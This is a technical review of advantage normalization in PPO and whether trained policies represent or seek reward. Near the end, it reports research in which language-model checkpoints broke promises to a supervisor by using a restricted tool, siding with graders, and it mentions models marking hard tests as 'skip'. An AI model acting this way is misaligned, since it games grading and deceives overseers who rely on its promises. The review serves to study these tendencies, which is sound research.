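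Like any baseline error, this leftover level cancels in the expected gradient, except where PPO's clipping prevents this. In an example from *SeeUPO*, a state is worth 10 points more than the start, and two actions there have true advantages of +2 and −5. With the starting value as the baseline, their credits become 12 and 5. Because the bad action's credit is now positive, clipping limits how far its probability can rise, when it should limit how far it can fall. The probabilities of two actions cannot both rise, and the objective still favors the one with a credit of 12, so *SeeUPO*'s conclusion that the bad action becomes more likely does not follow. With more actions, the bad one could gain probability at the expense of others once the good one reaches its limit.

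## What ablation studies of PPO found

Normalizing advantages has improved PPO, harmed it or made no clear difference in ablation studies, depending on the task and the rest of the setup. In these studies, researchers train the same system with and without one component and compare the results. The oldest, from 2020, mostly used small networks to control simulated robots. Since 2025, several groups have run similar comparisons on language models.

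### The first studies, on simulated robots

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, listed nine changes that OpenAI's reference code makes to PPO and that the 2017 paper describes barely or not at all. They had enough computing power to fully test four: clipping the critic's updates, reward scaling, weight initialization, and a falling learning rate. They trained PPO on two walking robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, with all 16 combinations of these changes, and compared five runs of each combination at its best learning rate. Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each made a large difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores. Such code-level changes affected performance more than the choice between PPO and its predecessor, TRPO.

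Advantage normalization is not among the nine changes, so these results are no evidence for or against it. The finding about reward scaling doesn't apply to advantage normalization either, because reward scaling also changes what the critic learns.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested advantage normalization as one of more than 50 design choices in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They grouped choices that seemed likely to interact and sampled options at random within each group. One group covered two kinds of clipping and the normalization of observations, critic targets and advantages. The learning rate varied in every group.

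They scored each configuration by its return averaged over all of training, so that configurations that learned faster scored higher, and took the median of three runs. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly the best score to expect from 20 random configurations.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference, while normalizing the critic's targets mattered a great deal. Normalizing the targets was crucial for two simulated robots (HalfCheetah and Humanoid), helped slightly on two others, and clearly hurt on Walker2d. They could not explain why the scale of the values mattered so much, but suspected that it changes how fast the critic learns. They advised readers to always normalize observations and to try normalizing the critic's targets, but gave no advice about normalizing advantages.

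Basing the score on the best configurations made a null result more likely. If normalization mainly changes the size of the policy's steps, a different learning rate can compensate for it. Normalization could therefore have a large effect at one fixed learning rate and almost none after tuning.

Hsu and colleagues compared PPO with and without normalization using one set of hyperparameters for eight robot tasks, with ten runs of a million steps per task. Normalization raised the reward on some tasks and lowered it on others. They did not explain what distinguishes the two groups of tasks.

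Their experiments on reward scaling help to separate its effect on the policy from its effect on the critic. Scaling more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, and multiplying all rewards by one well-chosen constant worked as well as the reference code's running estimate. With an accurate critic, such a constant would cancel when PPO normalizes the advantages. But early in training, the normalized advantages had a visibly different distribution with scaling than without. The benefit therefore probably came through the critic, which is consistent with the strong effect Andrychowicz and colleagues found for the critic's targets.

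The ICLR Blog Track's guide to the reference code contains no ablations of its own and cites Andrychowicz and colleagues for the effect of advantage normalization. It lists scores of about 275, 114 and 409 on the Atari game Breakout for three versions of OpenAI's own code, which shows why comparisons between different implementations are unreliable. A gap between two libraries could come from any of dozens of details, so only experiments that change normalization alone can show its effect.

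### A navigation task where normalization did harm

*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* came to a much more negative verdict on advantage normalization. The agents had to reach given coordinates in simulated houses they had never seen, and were scored from 0 to 100, with less credit for detours. The researchers combined three sets of sensors, two image networks (a small one with three layers and the deeper ResNet18), two sets of hyperparameters and two collections of houses, and tested each combination with and without normalization. They did five runs of each version, which made 240 agents, each trained for 75 million steps.

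These are the average scores with the second set of hyperparameters, which usually did better:

| Sensors and houses | Small network, normalized | Small network, raw | ResNet18, normalized | ResNet18, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color camera, Gibson | 11.2 | 63.2 | 68.0 | 68.4 |
| Color camera, Matterport3D | 0.0 | 37.6 | 40.1 | 37.9 |
| Color and depth, Gibson | 77.4 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| Color and depth, Matterport3D | 45.9 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
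| Depth only, Gibson | 81.9 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Depth only, Matterport3D | 65.9 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 66.9 |

With the small network, normalization lowered the average score in all 12 comparisons across both sets of hyperparameters. Most of the gaps were modest, but with only a color camera and the second set of hyperparameters, training with normalization usually failed. The average score there was 11.2, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19.6, which is about what one successful run and four complete failures would give.

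With ResNet18, agents scored higher with normalization in some comparisons and lower in others, and the researchers report no significant difference. One comparison from the first set of hyperparameters looks like an exception, because the confidence intervals don't overlap. With a color camera on Gibson, the agents scored 60.1 with normalization and 65.4 without.

With normalization, an agent's score also sometimes collapsed midway through training and then recovered. This happened with both networks. The averages in the table barely show these temporary collapses because they use each run's best checkpoint on the validation houses.

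They recommended leaving normalization out. When they limited training to one day on one GPU instead of 75 million steps, however, the results were mixed. Normalization raised the score from 19.4 to 24.3 in one comparison with ResNet18 but lowered it by a few points in others. They suspect that normalization gives the policy's loss more weight early on, which speeds up early learning but worsens the final result.

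To find the cause of the harm, they kept the normalization's divisor from falling below 1 and replaced the mean and standard deviation of each minibatch with running averages. The lower limit should matter here because rewards are small before an agent starts reaching its goal. A step of 0.25 meters straight toward the goal gives a reward of 0.24, and a turn on the spot gives −0.01. The standard deviation of the advantages, σ, can then be well below 1.

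With both changes, the small network's score on Gibson with a color camera rose from 11.2 to 61.8, close to the 63.2 it reached with raw advantages. The researchers conclude that a small σ probably caused the early harm. But they made both changes at once, so the running averages may have contributed. The sudden collapses later in training continued, and neither explanation accounts for them.

### Tuning and the scale of rewards

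One argument for normalization is that it makes PPO easier to tune, because the same learning rate and entropy bonus should suit tasks with different rewards. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on five simulated robots. They compared plain PPO with six variants, each with one kind of normalization. They tried every version with 625 combinations of four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and the critic, the weight of the entropy bonus, and λ. They ran each combination 200 times per robot, for a total of over 4.3 million runs across all versions.

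They rescaled the scores to make the robots comparable, then computed two averages for each version. The first uses the best hyperparameters for each robot, and the second uses the single combination that works best across all robots. The difference between the two averages is the algorithm's sensitivity. Suppose one combination scores 0.9 on the first of two robots and 0.5 on the second, while another scores 0.6 and 0.8. Tuning each robot separately gives an average of 0.85, and using either combination for both robots gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

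Normalizing advantages in each minibatch raised both PPO's separately tuned score and its sensitivity. The score rose by more than the sensitivity, so the average for the best single combination of hyperparameters must have improved too. Percentile scaling, the method DreamerV3 uses, raised the sensitivity by more than the score, with or without a lower limit on the divisor, so its best single combination did worse than plain PPO's.

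The setup used by Adkins and colleagues may explain why normalization helped here, when Andrychowicz and colleagues found almost no effect. Adkins and colleagues switched off reward scaling, reward clipping and observation normalization by default, so advantage normalization may have provided benefits that those steps usually provide. Their entropy bonus also had a weight of at least 0.001 in every run, and the balance between advantages and entropy depends on the units of reward. The values they tried for this weight and for the learning rates were a factor of ten apart, too coarse to compensate exactly for a change in scale. They didn't test these explanations, and they note that their measure depends on the set of tasks.

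Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied much larger differences in reward in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, which added five techniques from DreamerV3 to PPO. They tested the modified PPO on 57 Atari games, whose maximum scores range from 10 points to 89 million, and on 35 robot tasks with returns between 0 and 1,000. They ran each version three times on the games and five times on the robot tasks.

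The techniques helped mainly on Atari games with unclipped rewards, where PPO recovered most of the performance it gets with reward clipping. With clipped rewards, the full set made little difference. On the robots, PPO with the full set did somewhat worse than plain PPO.

Symlog was by far the most useful technique. It compresses large targets before the critic learns to predict them, replacing each target x with sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), so 1 becomes 0.69 and a million becomes 13.8. Because symlog acts only on the critic, its success is further evidence that large rewards cause trouble there, which dividing the policy's advantages by σ can't prevent. On the five robots in the study by Adkins and colleagues, symlog lowered performance, perhaps because the rewards varied too little for it to help.

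Percentile scaling had only small effects in these experiments and worked best alongside PPO's advantage normalization. The two may be partly redundant, because the percentile range cancels if PPO first divides every advantage by the same range and then normalizes each minibatch. Sullivan and colleagues were therefore not testing percentile scaling as a replacement for normalization.

### Language models

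The evidence from language models is also mixed, and most of it comes from methods without a critic. *Magistral* compared GRPO with advantages divided by the minibatch standard deviation, divided by the group standard deviation, and not divided at all. The choice had no significant effect on test performance or on how quickly answers grew longer. The developers kept minibatch normalization, citing Andrychowicz and colleagues, although that study found it made little difference.

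Two other choices in *Magistral* reduced the chance of seeing a difference. The developers had removed problems that an earlier model never or almost always solved, which cut the mathematics set from about 501,000 problems to 38,000. During training they also dropped every group whose answers were all right or all wrong. Both steps keep the rewards varied, so σ is less likely to become very small.

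In *Part I*, a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty of the problems. The easy set had 5,000 problems, mostly from school mathematics, and the hard set had 5,000 from a more advanced collection. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and each batch held eight answers to each of 128 prompts.

On the easy problems, the policy soon gave almost uniformly correct answers. The standard deviation of the rewards (σ) fell quickly, so dividing by it enlarged the updates and made training unstable. Subtracting the mean without dividing was more stable and gave better accuracy. On the hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the two versions did about equally well. This contrast is the most direct evidence that the effect of the division depends on σ.

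In a second experiment, Liu, Liu and colleagues subtracted each group's mean and compared two divisors. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch worked better than dividing by that of each group. They attribute this to smaller updates, which is plausible if the batch standard deviation is computed from the raw rewards. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.3 within large groups but 0.5 over the whole batch, because the batch also includes the difference between easy and hard prompts. Dividing by 0.5 instead of 0.3 makes every advantage 40% smaller. Part of the improvement could therefore come from smaller steps, which a lower learning rate might also produce.

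They also report that normalizing entirely within the batch works more reliably when rewards have a larger scale. This is hard to explain if a larger scale means all rewards are multiplied by the same factor, since both kinds of normalization cancel that factor. Differences between runs or some other feature of the setup may be responsible.

Leaving out the division can also do harm, as *SeeUPO*'s results on AppWorld showed.

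In August 2026, Qi and colleagues tested normalization with a critic. They started from the default settings of verl, a widely used training library, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% on these problems, so failure would suggest a flaw in the algorithm rather than a lack of ability in the model. Training ran for 1,500 iterations, each using 1,024 answers split into four minibatches.

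One study changed the algorithm one step at a time. With PPO's usual clipping, the training reward rose and then collapsed. Limiting the absolute change in each token's probability, instead of the ratio, fixed this. The next step confined the critic's estimates to the possible range of rewards and trained the critic on the final reward. The study removed advantage normalization only after these changes. The training reward then stayed about the same, while accuracy improved on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training set.

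With normalization, the largest advantages grew in magnitude as the policy approached perfect performance, because normalization divides by a standard deviation that shrinks as failures become rare. With an accurate baseline, a wrong answer's normalized advantage is about −9.9 at a success rate of 99% and about −32 at 99.9%, while its raw advantage stays close to −1. A few remaining errors can dominate an update, and some of them may come from flawed problems or a faulty checker.

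Removing normalization helped less on a set of about 40,000 problems. Restoring it there made the results only modestly worse, probably because the policy was still far from solving all of them. Qi and colleagues also trained models with 30 billion parameters and found clear gains over a standard critic-based method, but in those runs they changed both the critic's output range and the normalization, so the gains can't be credited to raw advantages alone.

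### What could reconcile the results

The best-supported explanation is the size of σ during training. If σ hardly changes, normalization roughly multiplies the advantages by a constant, which has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. If σ becomes very small, normalization amplifies whatever variation remains, including noise. This happened early in the navigation task and late in training on easy mathematics problems. In *Magistral*, the selection of problems made a very small σ less likely.

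A convergence bound by Hsu and colleagues gives this a more exact form. It applies to a version of PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping, and limits how far the policies can fall short of the best one over the course of training. With step size η, each iteration adds an error of

η² × E[A²]

where E[A²] is the average squared advantage. With raw advantages, this error disappears as the advantages approach zero. Normalization in effect replaces η by η/σ. Since E[A²] is about σ² when the advantages average zero, the error stays near η², however good the policy becomes. A falling learning rate would counteract this.

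The explanation is incomplete. Hsu and colleagues found that σ fell on some robot tasks and rose on others, but they did not show that normalization hurt on the tasks where it fell. In the navigation study, the collapses later in training continued even when σ could not drop below 1.

Larger minibatches give more accurate estimates of σ. For independent, normally distributed advantages, the estimate is typically off by about 9% with 64 samples and 1.6% with 2,048. Rare large advantages make the error much larger. Language-model training often uses large batches, and *Magistral* kept its minibatches as large as its batches, so its normalization should have been fairly stable.

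Noise from small minibatches can't explain the navigation results on its own, because the outright failures occurred with minibatches of 384 steps, not with the smaller ones of 128. The researchers had also doubled the clipping limit from 0.1 to 0.2, which allows larger policy changes and may have made training more fragile. The 384 steps also weren't independent, since they came from only three simulated houses.

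Adam already cancels a constant scaling of the gradient, so normalization can make a difference mainly when σ changes faster than Adam adapts, or when the policy's gradient competes with another one. In the navigation agents, the policy and critic shared most of their layers, and dividing by a small σ strengthened the policy's gradient relative to the critic's, as the researchers suspected. Adkins and colleagues used separate networks with separate optimizers, so the policy and critic gradients did not compete, although the entropy bonus still competed with the advantages.

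Studies also differ in Adam's small constant ε. According to the ICLR Blog Track, Engstrom and colleagues used 10⁻⁸ instead of the reference code's 10⁻⁵. Removing advantage normalization should matter more with the larger ε.

A single experiment could distinguish between these explanations by recording σ and varying normalization together with the optimizer, batch size and layer sharing. None of the studies did this. For now, the results support the view that normalization is most likely to hurt when σ becomes very small and most likely to help when nothing else adjusts the scale of rewards.

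### What the studies measured

All the comparisons measured how normalization affected performance and stability. The robot studies used the return, the navigation study used successful trips and their length, and the language-model studies used training reward and accuracy on test problems. None of them tested whether the policy encodes return by predicting return from the policy's activations or by altering those activations.

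Scores don't show whether a policy has learned the absolute level of return. In the ten-step game, policies trained on raw and normalized advantages could both play perfectly, whether or not either represents the score. A failed run doesn't show this either, because oversized updates can ruin a policy regardless of what it represents.

Most of the ablations also kept the baseline. The versions with raw advantages still subtracted the critic's estimate or the group's mean reward, so they restored the units of return but not its level. The batch-level normalization that Liu, Liu and colleagues tested is a partial exception, because it subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch. If 60% of the answers in a batch are right, every right answer has a credit of +0.4 before division by the standard deviation, even on a prompt where all eight answers are right. The prompt's high level of return remains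 in the sampled credits, although it cancels in the expected gradient.

Some of the studies measured more than scores. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far the policy's action probabilities moved in each update. *Magistral* examined how the model's weights changed during training and found a direction along which both answer length and reward increased. Neither measurement shows whether the network represents expected reward.

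Qi and colleagues came closest, but they measured the critic. They computed the share of the variation in returns that its estimates explain:

explained variance = 1 − Var(target − estimate) / Var(target)

An explained variance of 1 means that the critic's estimates match the target up to a constant. With GAE targets at λ = 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1 even though training was unstable. Those targets contain the critic's own earlier estimates, so the critic was largely predicting its own output. Explained variance measured how well the critic predicted actual returns only after the researchers used the final reward as the target.

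## Does relative credit imply a policy without absolute return?

None of the ablation studies looked for return inside a policy network. There is an argument that would settle the matter without looking:

1. The policy's updates contain only relative, rescaled credit.
2. A network comes to encode only what its updates favor.
3. Knowing the absolute return never helps a policy choose between actions.
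4. Therefore the policy does not encode absolute return.

The argument is strongest for states H and L, where the two actions return 101 and 100 in H, and 1 and 0 in L. With an accurate critic, the updates in the two states are identical, so they don't reward the network for telling H from L. A policy that treats the two states alike plays just as well and has less to learn. In the ideal case of the ten-step game, part of the conclusion is certain. Training on either copy produces the same network, so the network cannot encode how many points a round yields.

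The identical networks could still represent one position as more promising than another. Whether they do depends on each of the three premises.

### Scores built from comparisons

The updates contain only relative credit if the critic is accurate and clipping removes nothing. Even then, the absolute level of return affects how actions compare when one of them can end the episode, and with right-or-wrong rewards the credits are enough to infer the success rate. But a policy can also learn about levels from relative credit when none of these exceptions applies.

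Suppose a game repeatedly offers two doors, each marked with one of 50 rooms worth between 0 and 100 points. Each update compares only two rooms, but a policy that chooses well for all 1,225 possible pairs, including pairs absent from training, must encode how all 50 rooms rank. The simplest way to store that ranking is one score per room. Chess ratings similarly put all players on one scale, although they come only from wins, draws and losses between pairs of players.

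The scores in this game would rank the rooms by expected return but would not determine how many points any room is worth, since adding 1,000 to every score changes no choice. The policy would also need the scores only when choosing a door, because once it is inside a room, that room's score doesn't affect what to do next.

### Where a policy could get information about return

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) defends a version of the view that a policy learns nothing about reward itself. Ringer describes training as a conscious model would experience it. The model wakes with no memories, takes some actions, falls unconscious, and wakes again slightly altered. It never "sees" the reward, which is only used to select its weights. Ringer compares this to selectively breeding dogs that sit on command without ever giving any dog a biscuit, and concludes that any goal the model learns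 will not be to get more reward.

In the comments on *Models Don't Get Reward*, a reader objected that methods such as PPO add a baseline or value function, which does train directly on rewards. Ringer replied that baselines and advantages change nothing for the policy network, which still only observes the environment and acts. The reader clarified that they meant the value function, as one part of the agent. Another reader pointed out that the policy and critic often share weights, and argued that in that case the policy gets practically all the information about reward it needs.

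A network can learn to encode a quantity it never receives as input. The critic, for example, isn't given the return as an input, but its loss trains it to predict the return. Ringer is right that the policy doesn't receive the return as an input either, but the policy's lack of a loss for predicting return is a better reason to doubt that it encodes return.

Relative credit doesn't prove that the policy lacks information about the absolute level of return, because a network can contain information that its updates never favored. If the level drops out of the expected gradient, the updates neither build a feature for it nor remove an existing one. Other weight changes might overwrite an existing feature as a side effect, and a penalty on large weights might slowly shrink it.

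Such a feature could come from three places. One is pretraining. Before PPO starts, a language model has already been trained on many texts about exams, code reviews and mistakes, and may be able to judge how likely an answer is to be right. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that the strategy a model ends up with can depend on which ones it tries at the start.

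If the critic shares layers with the policy, its loss also trains those layers to represent absolute return, though the policy's output doesn't have to use that information.

Features that the policy needs for choosing actions can also predict return, as the number of steps left could in the ten-step game. In Pong, for example, the positions of the ball and the paddle show when the policy is about to lose a point.

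### When knowing the return helps

When a policy can quit or decline to answer, the best choice depends on the expected return from continuing. Expected return also matters when the policy must infer from its rewards which task it is in.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained policies for this situation using a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. At each step, the network received the new observation, its last action and the resulting reward. They kept the internal state across all episodes of one task and reset it for the next. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the weights learn slowly over many tasks, while the internal state adapts quickly within one. They trained with TRPO, PPO's predecessor, using a learned baseline and optionally GAE.

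Some of the tasks were bandits, in which each arm gave 1 point with its own probability. The researchers drew these probabilities at random between 0 and 1 for every new task. Suppose the policy has tried one arm ten times and has one pull left. If the arm gave a point six times, the best estimate of its probability is 7/12, or about 0.58. An untried arm has an average probability of 0.5, so the policy should stay. If the arm gave a point four times, the estimate is 5/12, or about 0.42, and the policy should switch.

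To choose well, the policy must compare the rewards it has seen with 0.5, a level it cannot infer from the current task. It can learn that level from relative credit because, over many tasks, staying after six successes has a positive advantage on average, and staying after four has a negative one. Normalizing these advantages would not change their signs in a large enough batch.

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained policy earned 83.5 points on average. An approximation of the Gittins index, a strategy designed for such problems, earned 82.8. A policy that ignored its rewards would average about 50, so past rewards must have influenced the trained policy's actions. We can't tell from the score how much of the gain came from knowing absolute levels, because comparing the arms with each other also helps.

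With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the policy earned 438.9 points and the Gittins strategy earned 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it matched that strategy, so the gap came from the reinforcement learning rather than from what the network could represent.

Duan and colleagues also tested randomly generated tasks with ten states and average rewards centered on 1. With only ten episodes per task, the policy scored 156.2 points, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. They think it did better because it stopped exploring sooner. To stop at the right time, a policy has to judge whether a reward is good compared with those in its training tasks.

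Most PPO policies don't receive their rewards as a separate input, but the observation may contain them anyway. For example, many Atari games show the score on the screen. In his reply about baselines, Ringer made an exception for decision transformers, which take reward as an explicit input.

Past rewards also matter if the developer cares about risk. A common objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst rounds, such as the worst 10%. One way to maximize it is to minimize the expected shortfall below a target return while also searching for the best target. Suppose the target is 10 points and one step is left. A safe action gives 3 points, and a gamble gives 10 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing.

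| Points so far | Expected shortfall, safe action | Expected shortfall, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 7 | 6 |

To reach the target, the policy should play safe if it already has 7 points and gamble if it has none. Its choice must therefore depend on its current score, measured in the same units as the target. A policy that maximizes expected return always gambles, because the gamble averages 4 points and the safe option gives 3. The current score adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect that choice.

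*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy for CVaR generally depends on history, and *Return Capping* (2025) handles this by adding the sum of past rewards to the policy's input. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) traces this method to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, 2025) applies it to a wider class of objectives and calls it "stock augmentation". Standard PPO maximizes expected return, so its policy needs this extra input only when a developer changes the objective.

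### What actions reveal about reward

Even if a policy encoded absolute return, its actions might not show it. Skalse and colleagues worked out what an observer could infer about the reward from a policy's action probabilities, given unlimited data and full knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

An optimal policy reveals very little. In the state with Q-values of 10 and 6, it always picks the first action. It would do the same if the Q-values were 10 and 9.99, or 3 and −1,000. Formally, an observer can assign a new value Ψ(s) to every state in which the episode continues, as long as the new rewards satisfy

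E[ r(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the best actions and only for them. The best actions then achieve exactly the new value and all others fall short. The level, zero point and units of return are all open, and so is the relative size of the gaps between actions.

A soft policy picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best one, so its behavior reveals more than an optimal policy's does. As with an entropy bonus, the log-odds of choosing one action over another are the gap between their advantages divided by a constant, the temperature T. Doubling every reward therefore changes a soft policy, while an optimal policy picks the same action as before. An observer can recover the gap in points only if they know T, because a gap of 4 at a temperature of 2 produces the same behavior as a gap of 2 at a temperature of 1.

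Skalse and colleagues proved that if the temperature is known, only two kinds of change to the reward leave a soft policy unchanged. One is potential shaping. The other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, for example by giving 0 or 10 points depending on a coin flip instead of 5 points either way. Knowing the Q-values would rule out potential shaping, so the only information they add to a soft policy is the level of return.

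Inferring the reward's units from a real PPO policy is harder. With an entropy bonus and normalized advantages, the effective temperature depends on the batch standard deviation σ, which changes during training. A trained network is also neither exactly optimal nor exactly soft-optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes how an observer who assumes the wrong relationship between policy and reward can infer the wrong reward.

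All of these results are about the policy's actions. They leave open what its activations represent, because two networks can choose the same actions in every state even if only one of them computes the expected return.

### Pursuing return without its level or units

A policy could also pursue return without representing its level or units. Suppose a player in the ten-step game can choose between 4 certain successes and a gamble that yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. The two options average 4 and 5 points in copy A, and 9,000 and 10,000 points in copy B. A player who maximizes expected return chooses the gamble in both copies.

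This holds for every such choice, because a round's return in copy B is always 1,000 times its return in copy A plus 5,000. In expected-utility theory, an agent's preferences between gambles determine its utility function only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues apply this to rewards. If an agent ranks gambles over whole episodes by expected return, its preferences determine the reward (apart from rewards it can never reach) only up to a positive scale factor and potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state.

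The two identical networks from the ideal case could therefore both be maximizing return, which requires neither units nor a zero point. Distorting the trade-offs between outcomes would interfere with pursuing return. Clipping rewards to their sign does this, and so does normalization when a rare jackpot makes the policy avoid the better gamble.

The added constant must be the same for all the outcomes an agent compares. A per-step bonus doesn't meet this condition if the policy can end the episode, because the total bonus then depends on the episode's length.

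### Whether reward becomes the goal

We also can't safely infer that a policy pursues reward because its updates were based on reward. Ringer discusses CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Training had favored reaching the coin and running right equally, because the two had always gone together.

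In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that such agents generally will not come to value reward itself. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. A policy can also represent its chance of success without being a reward optimizer, for example if it uses that estimate only to decide when to say "I don't know".

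Turner mainly argues that reward during training makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is processing trash and bins, so training strengthens the computations that lead to putting trash away. If the robot later learns that the button changes its weights, it has no reason to press it. Pressing it could even make the robot care less about cleaning up trash, which by then is what it wants to do.

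Turner argues that selecting for policies that get a lot of reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim for it. Turner does expect some agents to develop weaker, secondary values around reward.

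A note added in 2023 limits Turner's essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Since REINFORCE can use the plain return as credit, the essay's argument does not depend on whether baselines or normalization remove the return's level and units from the updates.

The main objection is that training on many different tasks might favor a single goal that applies in every context. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests this could happen because widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced in more situations. For example, running to the right helps in one game, but trying to work out what earns reward could help in all of them. Turner had allowed for this possibility, but replied that broad training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Turner's essay also left open how pretraining a language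 model would affect the argument. A model that has already read about rewards and graders can reason about them from the start, and training can then strengthen that reasoning.

*Physics of RL* (2026) models the objection mathematically. In each attempt at a task, a policy either reasons about what earns reward or relies on skills specific to that task. The approach that earns more becomes more common, both approaches improve with practice, and part of the improvement carries over to other tasks. If reasoning about reward works better on average and carries over at least as well, it becomes the dominant approach once training includes enough different tasks, even if it was rare at first. Otherwise, reasoning about reward need not emerge. In the extreme case, a policy could memorize a good action for every situation in training and never represent reward.

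The model makes strong assumptions, such as that improving at one approach never improves the other, and nobody has yet tested it in experiments with trained networks. If the model is right, relative credit would not prevent reward-seeking, because the competition depends on which approach earns more reward, not on how much either earns.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looks for such behavior in language models. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguishes this from exploiting flaws in the scoring. For example, a model that always marks difficult software tests as "skip" may be following a narrow habit without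 considering the grader.

One experiment measured reward-seeking in an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. It trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task.

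| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing graders reward completion | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, the models also generally sided with the grader against users or developers more often as training progressed, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. So the models did not simply become more obedient to whichever authority the documents described.

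These results count against a confident reading of Turner's conclusion, but they don't refute it. The measure cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose. Following a grader's preferences also differs from trying to control the reward signal, for example by pressing the robot's button.

The content of the models' beliefs matters most for the question of absolute return. A model that believes graders prefer honesty to task completion ranks two behaviors, but the ranking has no level, zero point or units. Normalized advantages can reinforce acting on such a ranking just as well as raw returns can. Højmark and colleagues varied the models' beliefs and compared stages of training, but they did not vary how the training computed credit, so their results can't show whether normalization strengthens or weakens the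 tendency to act on these beliefs.

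## Measurements of return information in trained policies

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) looked for information about return in trained policies. They trained PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their levels from random seeds, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps per game. In one version, the policy and critic shared every layer except their output layers. In the other, they were separate networks with separate optimizers, so gradients from the critic's loss never reached the policy network.

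After training, the researchers let each agent play and recorded the policy's features, which are the numbers its network passes to the final layer. They also recorded the discounted return that the agent went on to earn from each step. From 4,096 steps they estimated the mutual information between the features Z and the return V:

I(Z; V) = H(V) − H(V | Z)

H(V) is the entropy of the return, a measure of how uncertain it is. H(V | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after observing the features. The difference is zero if the features contain no information about the return.

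Mutual information stays the same if we add 1,000 to every return or multiply every return by ten. It therefore shows whether the features distinguish promising positions from poor ones in the same game, but not whether they contain the zero point or units of return. In the ideal case of the ten-step game, the two identical policies would get the same result in copy A and copy B.

The table compares the separate networks with the shared one:

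| Information in the features about | Separate policy | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| The return | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The separate policy and critic networks specialized in different things, but both held more information about return than the shared network did. Garcin and colleagues call the policy's 37% figure surprising because the separate policy, unlike the shared network, was never trained to predict return.

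A policy shouldn't need this information, as the paper shows with an invented task in which an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The best policy only has to distinguish good parts from defective ones, but the critic needs the number of parts left, because each one is another chance to earn reward.

### Where the extra information came from

When the policy and critic have separate networks and optimizers, the critic can affect the policy only through the advantages. Garcin and colleagues consider two ways this could add information about return to the policy's features. The first is data collection, in which the critic influences which actions the policy learns, and these actions lead to observations that contain more information about return. The second is knowledge transfer, in which training on the critic's advantages makes the policy's network better at extracting that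 information from the same observations.

To tell these apart, they measured how much the observations O themselves reveal about return, and calculated the share that the features keep:

C = min( I(Z; V) / I(O; V), 1 )

Compression efficiency, C, is the share of the available information, I(O; V), that a network keeps. Knowledge transfer should raise C, while better data should raise I(O; V) and leave C about the same. The shared network kept 89.3% of the available information (standard error 2) and the separate policy kept 90.1% (standard error 4), while I(O; V) rose, which favors data collection over knowledge transfer as the explanation.

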